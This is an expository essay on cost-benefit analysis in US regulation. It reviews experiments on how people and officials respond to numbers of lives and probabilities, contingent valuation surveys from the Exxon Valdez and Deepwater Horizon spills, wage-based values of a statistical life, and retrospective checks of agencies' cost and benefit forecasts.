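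According to Sunstein's review, Heinzerling and Ackerman prefer a precautionary approach, in which regulators consider the worst case and act before the science is settled, even at the risk of wasting money. They compare this to US military spending in the Cold War. Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks of their own. For example, slow approval of medicines protects some patients from side effects but kills others who needed the drug sooner. He also asks how much precaution is enough. In one example, the strictest limit on arsenic costs $900 million a year and prevents at most five deaths, which is at least $180 million for each death prevented.

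Sunstein's objection defeats a principle that forbids every risk. The critics make the more modest claim that spending too much on safety is better than suffering a catastrophe. That advice is useful when one choice could end in disaster and the other could only waste money, but not when both could kill people. Regulators also still have to decide which disasters are plausible enough to worry about. Sunstein accepts strict regulation as insurance against catastrophe, but only after a careful look at the risks and costs.

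Legislators could instead choose a goal and ask analysts for the cheapest way to reach it, which is called cost-effectiveness analysis. Kelman would probably tolerate this, because he accepts modest efforts to estimate costs and benefits as long as agencies don't put dollar prices on things outside the market. If Congress wanted to prevent 90 of the pollutant's 100 yearly deaths, filters on most plants would do it for $350 million. Analysts wouldn't have to price lives, but Congress would still have to decide whether preventing the other 10 deaths was worth another $850 million.

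Sinden suggests absolute standards for irreversible ecological damage, with cost left out. She wants them because they give scattered members of the public more power against companies with a lot of money at stake, though she does not expect them to produce absolute results. This could matter for the invented pollutant, since the people exposed to it each have too little at stake to contest an agency's estimates. An absolute standard would give the companies less to argue about, but it could keep a very expensive mistake in place, because nobody would have to add up its cost.

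## Experiments on how people and officials respond to numbers

Both sides in this dispute make claims about how people think. Psychologists and economists have tested some of these claims by giving people the same decision in different forms and comparing the answers.

### Lives saved and lives at risk

In 1994 more than a million refugees fled from Rwanda into neighboring Zaire, where disease spread in the camps. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) asked 54 American undergraduates to imagine being officials of a small country deciding what to fund. Two options would each provide clean water and save 4,500 refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each option with a road project and a jobs program on a scale from −6 to +6. On average they slightly preferred the water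 program when it served the small camp (+0.45), but not when it served the large one (−0.20). When asked directly, 44 percent said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42 percent had no preference and 14 percent chose the larger camp.

Only one student mentioned that people in a crowded camp could riot over scarce water, and seven mentioned that they could infect each other again. Either risk might have been a sensible reason for the students' answers, but several of the seven used infection as an argument for helping the larger camp.

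A second experiment asked 162 students about a plane carrying equipment that could keep about 1,500 people alive in a small or large camp. The researchers excluded the 17 percent of students who thought it would save more people in a small camp. The others rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and would have sent the plane in 93 percent of the small-camp cases but only 59 percent of the large-camp cases. The equipment's chance of working affected their ratings much less than the size of the camp did. When that chance fell from 100 to 60 percent, cutting expected lives saved by 40 percent, the average rating fell only from 5.67 to 5.33. A rating scale has no natural units, so nobody can say exactly how far the rating should have fallen.

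Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues compare this to the way people perceive light. In some experiments a lamp four times as bright as another looks only twice as bright. The general formula is

perceived size = k × (actual size)^β,

where k is a constant and β is usually below 1. When β is below 1, each further death adds less to the impression of a tragedy, so saving a fixed number of people seems to achieve less when many others will die anyway. Another experiment, on deaths in wars, found a β of 0.32, which means that a war with ten times as many deaths seemed only about twice as bad. When the researchers gave the same deaths as a daily number, β rose to 0.99 and the distortion almost disappeared. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, still argues that a life loses value in people's eyes when it is one of many in danger. The victims of the invented pollutant, hidden among all the other deaths,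 are an extreme example.

In a third experiment, 165 students played the head of a charity and decided how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65 percent demanded more lives when the disease was more common. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. That works out to about $1,100 per life for the rarer disease and $100 for the more common one. At the value of a statistical life that US agencies use, saving one person would have justified the grant. A charity with a limited budget can reasonably demand more, but it has no obvious reason to demand more for one disease than another.

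The same students then saw three treatments together, along with how many lives each would save. A majority now preferred the treatment that would save the most people, although it would save the smallest share of those at risk. Only about 16 percent ranked the treatments by the share saved.

### Probability and strong feeling

Sunstein's theory of probability neglect predicts that people give the least weight to the odds when an outcome frightens them. He relies on a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid an imaginary chance of losing $20 or of getting a short, painful electric shock. As Sunstein reports it, the median amount people would pay to avoid losing $20 was $1 at a 1 percent chance and $18 at a 99 percent chance. To avoid the shock, it was $7 at 1 percent and $10 at 99 percent. The odds mattered far more for the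 money than for the shock, although even the answers about money were not strictly proportional, since $1 is five times the average loss from a 1 percent chance of losing $20.

Sunstein randomly divided 83 law students at the University of Chicago into four groups and asked how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water. Two groups read only that the risk was cancer, while the other two read a gruesome description of the cancer. The average answers were as follows.

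| Risk removed | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

A tenfold increase in risk multiplied the average payment by 2.7 with the plain description and by 1.8 with the vivid one. This fits the theory, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, and neither was the overall effect of the vivid description. The experiment does show that payments rose much less than the risk did.

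The answer options may have caused part of that. Students had to choose from $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400 and "$800 or more." The list did not include $10, the value US agencies would put on removing the smaller risk if the cancer were fatal. Students willing to pay several thousand dollars to remove the larger risk could not give that figure. These limits would probably have narrowed the gap between the groups even if every student had valued the risks in proportion to their size.

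People can also ignore probability when they have no strong feelings about a risk. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, whose work Sunstein cites, found that people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Each person saw only one of these numbers, and hardly anyone knows from experience whether a one-in-a-million risk is high.

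More information helps somewhat. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to nuclear waste, which angers people, with reactions to radon, a natural radioactive gas that mostly does not. Anger affected people's responses about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Comparing the danger with familiar risks reduced the effect to nearly that of a 2,000-fold difference.

Some information may make people's judgments of risk worse. In a 1997 study, the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave people two conflicting estimates of a risk, one from industry and one from government. They gave more weight to the higher estimate, whichever side it came from. An agency that publishes a wide range of estimates may therefore leave the public thinking mostly about the highest ones.

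### Deliberation and generosity

If feeling causes these errors, encouraging people to think should reduce them. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested this in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 for filling in an unrelated survey, then let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced starvation, while others read statistics about millions of hungry people in Africa.

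The first experiment had 121 participants. Those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17. Other participants first read a short lesson explaining that people respond more strongly to individuals than to statistics. The lesson narrowed the gap mainly by reducing donations to Rokia, which fell to $1.36. Donations in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26.

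Two other versions gave similar results. In one, with 159 people, adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced donations from $2.38 to $1.43. In the other, 165 people either worked on arithmetic problems or answered questions about their feelings before they saw the appeal. Donations to Rokia were $1.19 after the arithmetic and $2.34 after the questions about feelings. Donations in response to the statistics were about $1.50 in both groups.

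Later researchers failed to reproduce the effect behind these results, that people give more to an identified victim. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the study and found no sign of the effect, according to the entry on *Sympathy and callousness* in the replication database FORRT. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated a related experiment with 2,003 Americans. According to FORRT, they found no difference between what people would give to a single identified victim and to a single unidentified one. Opponents of calculation could use the original results to argue that it destroys sympathy and puts nothing in its place, but if Rokia's story does not make people give more, deliberation has no extra giving to take away.

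Deliberation also did not detectably increase giving to statistical victims in the original experiments, and this result matters more for neglected harms. But each group had only about 30 or 40 people, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest increase. Small and colleagues suspected that careful thought sometimes makes people more generous, for example toward foreigners who evoke little immediate sympathy.

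### Officials and decision aids

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested people whose jobs are closer to policy decisions than those of students or passers-by. They invited 1,469 US federal employees who work with evidence about government programs, and 191 of them, from 22 agencies, completed the survey. Most held senior positions.

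Each official read descriptions of six imaginary programs and, for each program, chose the highest cost at which it would still be worth funding, from under $1,000 to $1 billion. The descriptions gave the number of people reached, the effect on them and how long it lasted. Toma and Bell multiplied these together to measure impact. For example, suppose a program reaches a million people and persuades an additional 10 percent of them to click on an advertisement for a health group, and one in 100 of those people joins the group for a year. Its impact is 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 1,000 person-years.

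Different officials saw versions of the same program whose impact differed by a factor of up to 1,000. Toma and Bell estimated the elasticity of value with respect to impact, which is similar to the exponent β in the formula for perceived size. An elasticity of 1 means that a program with ten times the impact is valued ten times as highly. The officials' elasticity was 0.33, so ten times the impact roughly doubled the value. The officials paid most attention to how long the effects lasted. Reaching ten times as many people raised the value by only about 70 percent.

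Toma and Bell also tried two decision aids. One showed two versions of a program side by side. The other, a calculator, converted each possible total cost into a yearly cost per person helped, using only numbers the officials already had. In a separate experiment, 500 members of the public were given the same tasks. The last column of the table shows how much more people would pay for a program with 1,000 times the impact, calculated from each elasticity.

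| Group | Aid | Elasticity | Value of 1,000 times the impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | None | 0.33 | 10 times as much |
| Officials | Calculator | 0.53 | 38 times |
| Officials | Side by side | 0.59 | 60 times |
| Public | None | 0.21 | 4 times |
| Public | Calculator | 0.38 | 14 times |
| Public | Side by side | 0.46 | 25 times |
| Public | Both | 0.60 | 65 times |

Without an aid, the difference between officials and the public was not statistically significant. Both aids helped a great deal, but answers remained far from proportional. The results for the side-by-side aid somewhat overstate its benefit, because one of the two programs on the screen was always the version with the highest impact, and people recognized it as better without distinguishing much among the weaker versions.

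The low elasticity need not be a mistake, since an official might value launching a program for its own sake, whatever its size. But an aid that adds no new facts should not change the answers of someone who has already worked out what a program is worth. Toma and Bell also asked another 250 people how much a program's value should change when its impact rises tenfold. The median answer was also tenfold. Most people apparently accept that value should rise in proportion to impact but have trouble applying that rule.

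Both aids worked mainly by lowering the value officials placed on weak programs, and hardly changed what they would pay for the strongest ones. This resembles what Small and colleagues found, and it limits what calculation can do for a neglected harm. An aid can show an official that a popular program achieves little, but somebody still has to move the money to a better one. Officials who had already used an aid were also no better at judging the next program without it, so agencies would have to put the comparison into every document instead of relying on a training course.

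Toma and Bell warn that people give more weight to whatever a decision aid makes easy to see. A calculator that leaves out a benefit could make officials less likely to choose a good program.

*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) found that local officials gave a program's cost much less weight than its effect. In November 2025, 1,713 employees of US cities and counties compared pairs of imaginary programs, each described by 15 randomly varied facts, and said which they would recommend. A large effect made a program 28 percentage points more likely to be recommended than no effect, while low cost added only 5.7 points compared with high cost. The officials gave a large effect the same weight whether the program was cheap or expensive. Expressing the cost as a benefit-cost ratio made little difference.

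The officials were also poor judges of reliability. They were only 3.2 points more likely to recommend a program when its evaluation covered 5,000 people instead of 20, and they hardly distinguished a randomized experiment from a focus group. A large reported effect made them think the study was better. They were over 10 points more likely to recommend a program with a large effect when the researchers stated the effect as a percentage change. For instance, if 6 percent of a city's tenants face eviction, a fall of 1.5 percentage points is also a fall of 25 percent, which sounds more impressive.

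Only 0.7 percent of the people Spohn and colleagues contacted took part, and 72 percent of those were Democrats or leaned Democratic, so the exact numbers may not hold for local government as a whole. The pattern is still a problem for anyone who hopes that an impressive number will correct intuitive judgment, because an official who reacts strongly to a large effect and ignores the quality of the evidence can be misled by a bad analysis as easily as helped by a good one.

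### Anger at people who calculate

Kelman thought people protect some things by refusing to put a price on them. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people react to what Tetlock calls taboo trade-offs, which exchange something sacred for money. In one story, a hospital administrator can spend $1 million on a transplant that will save a young boy's life, or use the money for the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy. But when he had to choose between two children who both needed a transplant, they thought better of him for taking his time.

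The two stories may differ less than they seem to, because a hospital's other needs include treating other patients, so the $1 million might also save lives. This supports Solow's suggestion that officials compare lives with lives where they can. An agency that explained how many deaths the same money could prevent elsewhere might cause less anger than one that announced a price per death. The participants were angry because they still valued the boy's life, so the experiment does not confirm Kelman's stronger claim that pricing something makes people value it less.

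Viscusi found a similar reaction to companies in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000). He asked several hundred adults to act as jurors in the case of a car company that had chosen not to fix a safety defect that killed customers. They wanted to punish the company more severely if it had compared the cost of the repair with the value of the lives at stake. Penalties were also larger when the company had used a higher value of life, even though a higher value makes a company more willing to pay for safety. The jurors probably used the company's figure as a starting point and wanted the penalty to exceed it.

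Jurors have some grounds for being harsher on a company that estimated how many people its car would kill and sold it anyway. The company knew about the danger, and the law often punishes deliberate harm more than carelessness. But a company that never investigates the danger may be worse for its customers. If juries punish only companies that write down such estimates, managers have a reason to avoid writing them down. Regulators do not face punitive damages, but fear of press coverage and elections could tempt them to avoid written estimates too.

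### From judgments to decisions

The researchers assigned people to different versions at random, so these experiments can show that the way a problem is presented changes people's answers. They show much less about how governments decide, because Toma and Bell's officials each made a quick judgment alone about an imaginary program, while real funding decisions can take months and involve colleagues, lawyers and legislators. Even in Spohn and colleagues' imaginary city, favorable political conditions made a recommendation 8.9 points more likely than unfavorable ones.

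Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, came closer to measuring real decisions. In a large experiment with Brazilian municipalities, they told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Evidence can change what a government does, but reminder letters are cheap, simple and good for the mayor's budget, unlike a rule against a pollutant that nobody has noticed.

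Officials may also become less interested in gathering evidence after disappointing results. Briscese and List (2024) found that policymakers who had been too optimistic about a program corrected their views when they saw the results, but then wanted fewer experiments. Public support for policy experiments stayed high after disappointing results, although people lost some trust in the institutions running the experiments.

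## Surveys and wage data behind the dollar values

Toma and Bell's calculator used only numbers that officials already had. A cost-benefit analysis also needs prices, and analysts infer many of those, such as the value of a wetland or of avoiding a small risk of death, from people's survey answers or the extra pay they accept for riskier jobs. If people value preventing a large harm hardly more than preventing a small one, analysts can end up using that mistake as a price. This is a problem for supporters such as Sunstein, who defend cost-benefit analysis because it corrects the public's mistakes.

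Intuitive judgment matters more when people have to judge the size of a harm as well as put a dollar value on it. To value deaths, analysts need the public only to price a small risk, and they take the number of deaths from scientific studies. But to value a whole ecosystem, they often ask a single question that leaves people to judge the size of the harm.

### Surveys about nature

Economists can use market prices to value some environmental losses. If an oil spill kills fish, they can multiply the lost catch by its price. But a family in Ohio may care about Alaskan seabirds they will never see, and their purchases don't show this. Economists try to measure such values with surveys, a method called contingent valuation. A survey describes a harm and a program that would prevent it, and people either name the most they would pay for the program or vote for or against it at a stated cost.

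Researchers can't compare most of these survey answers with real purchases, so they check whether the answers are consistent. In a scope test, they tell one group of respondents about a small harm and another group about a larger one, then see whether the second group would pay more to prevent it.

The best-known failure comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). The researchers asked shoppers at two malls what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were dying. Three groups read that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The last column of the table shows the total payment per bird if 100 million households each paid the average amount.

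| Birds saved | Average offer | Median offer | Implied value of one bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | $4,000,000 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | $390,000 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | $44,000 |

Most of the statistical tests found no significant difference between the groups. Even if the $8 gap between the first group and the last is real, people would pay only 10 percent more to save 100 times as many birds. That is an elasticity of about 0.02, compared with 0.33 for Toma and Bell's officials.

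The questionnaire may have contributed to this. It described 2,000 birds as much less than 1 percent of the population and 200,000 as about 2 percent, so people who cared about the survival of the population might have considered both losses trivial. But that would not easily explain why they would pay $80 to prevent the smaller one. They may have been paying for the satisfaction of helping birds, which would be much the same however many they saved.

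### The Exxon Valdez dispute

Exxon paid for the bird study after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska in March 1989. Everyone involved expected the governments to claim damages on behalf of people who would never visit the sound. William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the bird survey to pass.

The State of Alaska paid for its own survey, described in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003). The researchers spent 18 months developing the questionnaire. Interviewers then visited a national sample of homes, and 75 percent responded. The interviewers described the damage and a program of escort ships that would prevent another such spill, then asked people whether they would vote for the program if it cost their household a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120. Support fell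 from 67 percent at the lowest tax to 34 percent at the highest.

The median household would pay about $30, which came to $2.8 billion for the country. This figure was cautious because the median doesn't reflect how much more than $30 some households would pay. Carson and colleagues later used averages instead and got totals of $4.9 billion and $7.2 billion from the same answers. Exxon settled the governments' lawsuits for $1 billion and had also spent over $2 billion on cleanup and restoration.

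All respondents read about the same damage, so the survey had no randomized scope test. Those who expected the next spill to be worse than the last would pay more to prevent it, even after Carson and colleagues adjusted for respondents' views on the environment. That suggests some sensitivity to scale, but people who worry more about oil spills might both expect more damage and offer more money.

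The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing federal rules on damages from oil spills, asked a panel of experts whether it could rely on such surveys. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, who had replied to Kelman a decade earlier, chaired the panel. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) found the bird result striking and hard to reconcile with rational choice. They also doubted that a household willing to pay $50 to prevent one kind of damage would pay $50 for every similar program, since the total could exceed its income.

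The panel thought surveys could produce results "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process" if they met certain conditions. It wanted researchers to draw random samples, interview people in person where possible, and phrase the question as a vote on a specific tax. Interviewers should remind people what else they could buy and which similar places remain undamaged. When in doubt, researchers should choose the design that gives the lower value. The panel would consider a survey unreliable if many people refused to answer or misunderstood the task, or if their answers responded too little to the size of the harm. The survey's designers would have to prove that it was reliable.

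The preference for low values was meant to offset people's known tendency to promise more than they pay. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of the bird study, Kevin Boyle, one of its authors, cites a review of 28 studies that compared hypothetical payments with real ones. The median overstatement was 35 percent.

### The Deepwater Horizon survey

BP's *Deepwater Horizon* well released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, and NOAA led a new survey that followed most of the panel's advice. After more than three years of preparation, interviewers spoke to 3,656 adults in their homes in 2013 and 2014, with a response rate of 48 percent. The interviewers said another spill would happen within 15 years and described a program that would completely prevent the damage from it. Each person voted for or against the program at a one-time tax set at one of five amounts.

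The researchers also randomly varied the damage described in the survey. One version covered oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The other added harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

| One-time tax | Support, smaller set of injuries | Support, larger set of injuries |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
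| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

The researchers used these votes to calculate a minimum average willingness to pay. People whose limit appeared to lie between $135 and $265, for example, counted as $135, and those who would accept the highest tax counted as $435. The result was $136 per household for the smaller set of injuries and $153 for the larger. Multiplying $153 by 112.6 million households gave $17.2 billion.

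Support was higher for the larger set at every tax, so the survey passed its scope test. The $17 gap is about 1.8 times its standard error. If the extra injuries made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the expected direction 3 or 4 percent of the time.

The total is less reliable than the comparison. About four-fifths of the $153 comes from the 28 percent of people who voted yes at $435. If the highest tax had been $265, the same votes would have given a minimum average of about $105. This is a common problem. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 120 sets of yes-or-no votes from 51 articles and found that estimates often changed substantially with the statistical method. The method could also determine whether two groups differed significantly. In 22 percent of price comparisons, more people said yes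 at the higher price, perhaps because the samples were small.

BP settled in 2016 for $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources. The details are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the survey mattered.

### Whether passing the test is enough

A household that would pay $136 to prevent the smaller set of injuries would pay only an eighth more to protect the dolphins, corals, snails, fish and turtles as well. We can't tell from economic theory whether that is too little, because nobody knows how much people care about corals compared with marshes. The difference might reflect what people value, or they might have been paying mostly for the general idea of a clean Gulf.

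Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, object that the usual scope test checks only whether a difference is statistically significant, not whether it is large enough. They found only three studies that made it possible to judge the size. One proposed remedy is the adding-up test. If people would pay $30 to clean up a river and, once that is done, another $20 to clean up a nearby lake, they should pay about $50 for both. Declining interest in further cleanups can't explain a failed test, because the $20 already assumes that the river is clean. In the Gulf survey, researchers could have asked a third group what it would pay to prevent only the extra injuries, assuming the smaller set was already prevented. That group should offer about $17. An offer of $100 would suggest that people were paying for a good cause regardless of what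 it included.

Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, tested whether the values people gave for parts of a package of water improvements added up to the value they gave for the whole, and found that they did not. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, replies that their data were poor, that their survey was flawed, and that BP had funded them to discredit the method. Whitehead himself had worked for the State of Florida on its damage claim against BP. He admits that an earlier version of his criticism misused confidence intervals. In his corrected calculation, the sum of the parts falls within the range of plausible values for the whole package. But he describes that range as very wide, so the result reflects the weakness of the data more than it shows whether people's answers add up.

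Whitehead thinks researchers can use a response's elasticity to judge whether it is plausible, without an adding-up test. The two sides also disagree about individual studies. The critics faulted a survey by Chapman, Bishop and colleagues for showing too small an effect. In *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016), the researchers reply that the critics misread the survey.

Failures are common even on the easier test. *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung 2025) cites a review in which 27 of 59 studies of nonuse values failed. In Chung's own experiment, people watched a nine-minute presentation about the Amazon rainforest, either in virtual reality or as ordinary video, then valued programs to protect 20 and 50 percent of it. The elasticity was just under 0.6 in both formats, so people would pay about 70 percent more to protect two and a half times as much forest. They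 were far more sensitive to scope than people in the bird study, but each person saw both programs, which made the difference in size obvious. Arrow and colleagues had warned against that design because it can force people to look consistent. Chung also had no group that only read a text, so the experiment cannot show that the pictures helped.

The economist Jerry Hausman considers contingent valuation hopeless, and the OECD quotes his view that "no number is still better than a contingent valuation number." But a missing number can end up being treated as zero, like the unpriced wildlife in the pollutant example. A survey that passes a scope test is better evidence than an implied zero because it shows at least that people noticed what they were being asked to pay for, though not that they would pay the amount they named.

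### Wages in risky jobs

For deaths, US agencies rely mostly on what people do. Economists compare the pay of workers who have similar education and experience but face different risks of being killed at work. A typical equation is

log(wage) = a + b × risk + effects of education, experience and other differences.

Suppose economists measure risk in yearly deaths per 100,000 workers and find that b is 0.002. One more death per 100,000 then goes with about 0.2 percent more pay, or $120 a year for someone who earns $60,000. Each year, a group of 100,000 such workers would receive $12 million in extra pay, and on average one more of them would die. The value of a statistical life is therefore $12 million.

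The largest difficulty is separating pay for danger from pay for other things. If dangerous jobs are also hot and noisy, and half of the $120 is compensation for the heat and noise, the true value is $6 million. The estimate can also be too low, because people with skills not recorded in the data may choose work that is both safer and better paid. Economists often have to assign each worker the average risk of an industry or occupation, so an accountant at a logging company may appear to face a logger's risk. Researchers and journals also tend to prefer clear positive results, which can raise the published average.

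Workers' mistakes about risk also affect the estimate. If they believe the extra risk is twice as large as it is, they are demanding $120 for what they think is a risk of two in 100,000, so the value they actually put on safety is again $6 million. Workers see some accidents and have money at stake, so they may judge risk better than people answering a survey, but few could say whether their yearly risk is four in 100,000 or eight. Those with few other job offers may accept danger for very little extra pay. The wage data also exclude children and retired people, whom many regulations protect.

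The Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $13.7 million in 2024 prices. The Environmental Protection Agency starts from $7.4 million in 2006 prices, or about $11.5 million after inflation to 2024. The $7.4 million figure comes from 26 older studies, five of which were contingent valuation surveys rather than wage studies. The Department of Health and Human Services uses about $13 million and repeats its calculations with values about 50% lower and 50% higher.

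Surveys can also mislead an agency, because the dollar value they produce can depend on which risk the researchers ask about. In Sunstein's arsenic experiment, the average answers to the plain description imply a value of $71 million per statistical life for the smaller risk and $19 million for the larger one.

### What multiplication can fix

Once an agency has chosen a dollar value for preventing a death, 1,000 deaths count for ten times as much as 100, even if people barely react to the difference. An error in that value changes both totals by the same proportion, so it cannot change which harm is larger. The analyst makes the total proportional to the number of deaths, a principle most people in Toma and Bell's study endorsed. This is the strongest reply to the charge that cost-benefit analysis merely repeats the public's mistakes, although the calculation assumes that each person's risk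 is small.

The dollar value placed on a life still affects which rule an agency chooses. For the invented pollutant, moving from filters on the largest plants to filters on most plants costs an extra $250 million and saves 40 more people, or $6.25 million per life saved. If deaths would start falling immediately, that step is worthwhile at $12 million per life but not at $6 million. The ban is not worthwhile at any value the agencies use.

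Multiplication also works for lost fishing trips, because economists can estimate the value of one trip from what anglers spend on travel. It does not work for the bird survey, where an agency using the first group's price per bird would value 200,000 birds at $800 billion, while the third group's answers put them at $8.8 billion. The Gulf spill has no obvious unit to price. The $17.2 billion covers one list of injuries, and an agency cannot halve it for a spill half as large without assuming that value is proportional to damage, which the survey was supposed to test.

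Such a total is most useful when it is far from the program's cost. A program that prevented the same injuries for $2 billion would pass a cost-benefit test even if people had overstated eightfold what they would pay. If the program cost $15 billion, an overstatement of 35 percent would make it fail.

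## Checks of US regulatory forecasts against what happened

Even with a perfect dollar value for each death avoided, an agency has to forecast how much companies will spend to comply with a rule and how much it will reduce pollution. Economists have gone back to some rules years later and compared these forecasts with what happened. They have also added up the forecasts for many rules and looked for signs that analysis changes agencies' decisions.

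### Predicted and actual costs

In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared agencies' cost forecasts for 28 rules with later estimates of their actual costs, most of them by independent researchers. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

An earlier version of the paper, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), covers 25 rules and shows where the errors came from. Total cost depends on the cost of removing each unit of pollution and on how many units companies remove, so the researchers checked the forecasts of each separately. They called a forecast accurate if the later figure was within 25 percent of it or within the agency's own range.

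| Forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) overestimated unit costs six times and underestimated them six times. When they overestimated total costs, it was often because they had expected a rule to remove more pollution than it did.

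A total cost below the forecast can therefore mean that a rule did less good than expected. Suppose the government requires filters on most of the plants that emit the invented pollutant. It expects companies to spend $350 million a year and prevent 90 deaths, for a net benefit of $550 million. If engineers invent a filter that costs half as much, the cost falls to $175 million and the net benefit rises to $725 million. If a third of the plants ignore the rule instead, the cost falls to about $233 million, but the rule prevents only 60 deaths and the net benefit falls to about $367 million. Someone who looked only at spending would conclude in both cases that the government had overestimated the cost. The second case resembles OSHA's 1976 limit on coke oven emissions, where industry spent far less than expected mainly because many plants did not fully comply.

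Harrington and colleagues found their 25 rules by searching the literature and asking more than 50 experts for rules with detailed cost estimates from before and after, so the sample was not random. Eight of the rules used market incentives such as tradable permits, which are rare in practice, and agencies had overestimated costs for seven of those. Among the other 17 rules, agencies overestimated total costs for eight and underestimated them for two, but for four of the eight overestimates, compliance had differed substantially from what the agency expected. The EPA also paid for part of the study, and Morgenstern was on leave from a senior job there. Even so, the counts make it hard to believe that agencies routinely understate companies' costs in order to regulate more.

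EPA (2014) later published four case studies of its own. They were difficult to do because there was little comprehensive information about the cost of treatment technologies.

### Why cost forecasts run high

Agencies seldom predict improvements in technology. When the EPA estimated the cost of cutting sulfur dioxide from power plants, analysts assumed that smoke-cleaning equipment would remove 80 to 85 percent of the gas, but the equipment typically removed about 95 percent. Plant operators also found that they could mix far more low-sulfur coal into their fuel than expected.

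Regulations sometimes cost less than forecast even without new technology. Before the government limited a chemical called hexachlorobenzene in cattle, officials estimated that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. According to Harrington and colleagues, farmers took various steps to adapt and had to destroy three animals.

Agencies also have reasons to estimate costs on the high side. Many laws oblige them to show that companies can meet a standard with existing technology, so they report the cost of that technology even though companies may find something cheaper. Much of the data comes from the regulated industry. Companies complain if an estimate is too low but have no reason to object if it is too high, so agencies correct underestimates more often than overestimates. Officials may loosen a rule at the last minute without updating its estimated cost.

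These comparisons cover only what companies spend to comply. Agencies usually leave out managers' time, discouraged investment and price changes elsewhere in the economy. In some economic models, the long-run cost of regulation is 30 to 50 percent higher than companies' direct spending, though Harrington and colleagues point out that nobody has tested such models against real outcomes. An agency could therefore overestimate compliance spending and still underestimate the total cost to society.

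### Why researchers check benefits less often

Reviewing a rule after it takes effect costs money and may embarrass the agency that issued it. Researchers also have to estimate what would have happened without the rule, since nobody can observe it. This is usually a bigger problem for benefits than for costs. If filters prevented 90 deaths from the invented pollutant, ordinary yearly variation in the death records would hide the improvement.

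Researchers can measure whether the pollution fell. To work out how many lives that saved, they often have to use the same kind of risk estimate that the agency used in its forecast. If that estimate is wrong, the check will contain the same error as the forecast.

*Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern 2018) summarizes nine case studies containing 34 comparisons of forecasts with outcomes. Analysts had overestimated costs 10 times and underestimated them twice. Their forecasts of benefits or effectiveness were too high 10 times, too low 6 times and accurate 6 times. Morgenstern sees a slight tendency to overestimate both.

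His totals combine programs with very different results. Nine of the ten cost overestimates come from two programs, efficiency standards for home appliances and federal loans for sewage treatment, which also account for five of the six cases in which benefits were underestimated. In the remaining programs, analysts overestimated benefits or effectiveness in 10 of 13 comparisons and underestimated them in one. Eleven of those 13 comparisons concern industrial pollution, and several use the same database, so they are not 13 independent tests. Critics of regulation still have reason to complain about the overestimates, because a rule that removes half the expected pollution may not be worth its cost.

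One of the other two is a federal rule meant to keep salmonella out of eggs. The economist Randall Lutter compared infections from the type of salmonella found in eggs with infections the rule should hardly have affected, those from types found in poultry but not eggs. He detected no effect of the rule, though he might have missed a modest one.

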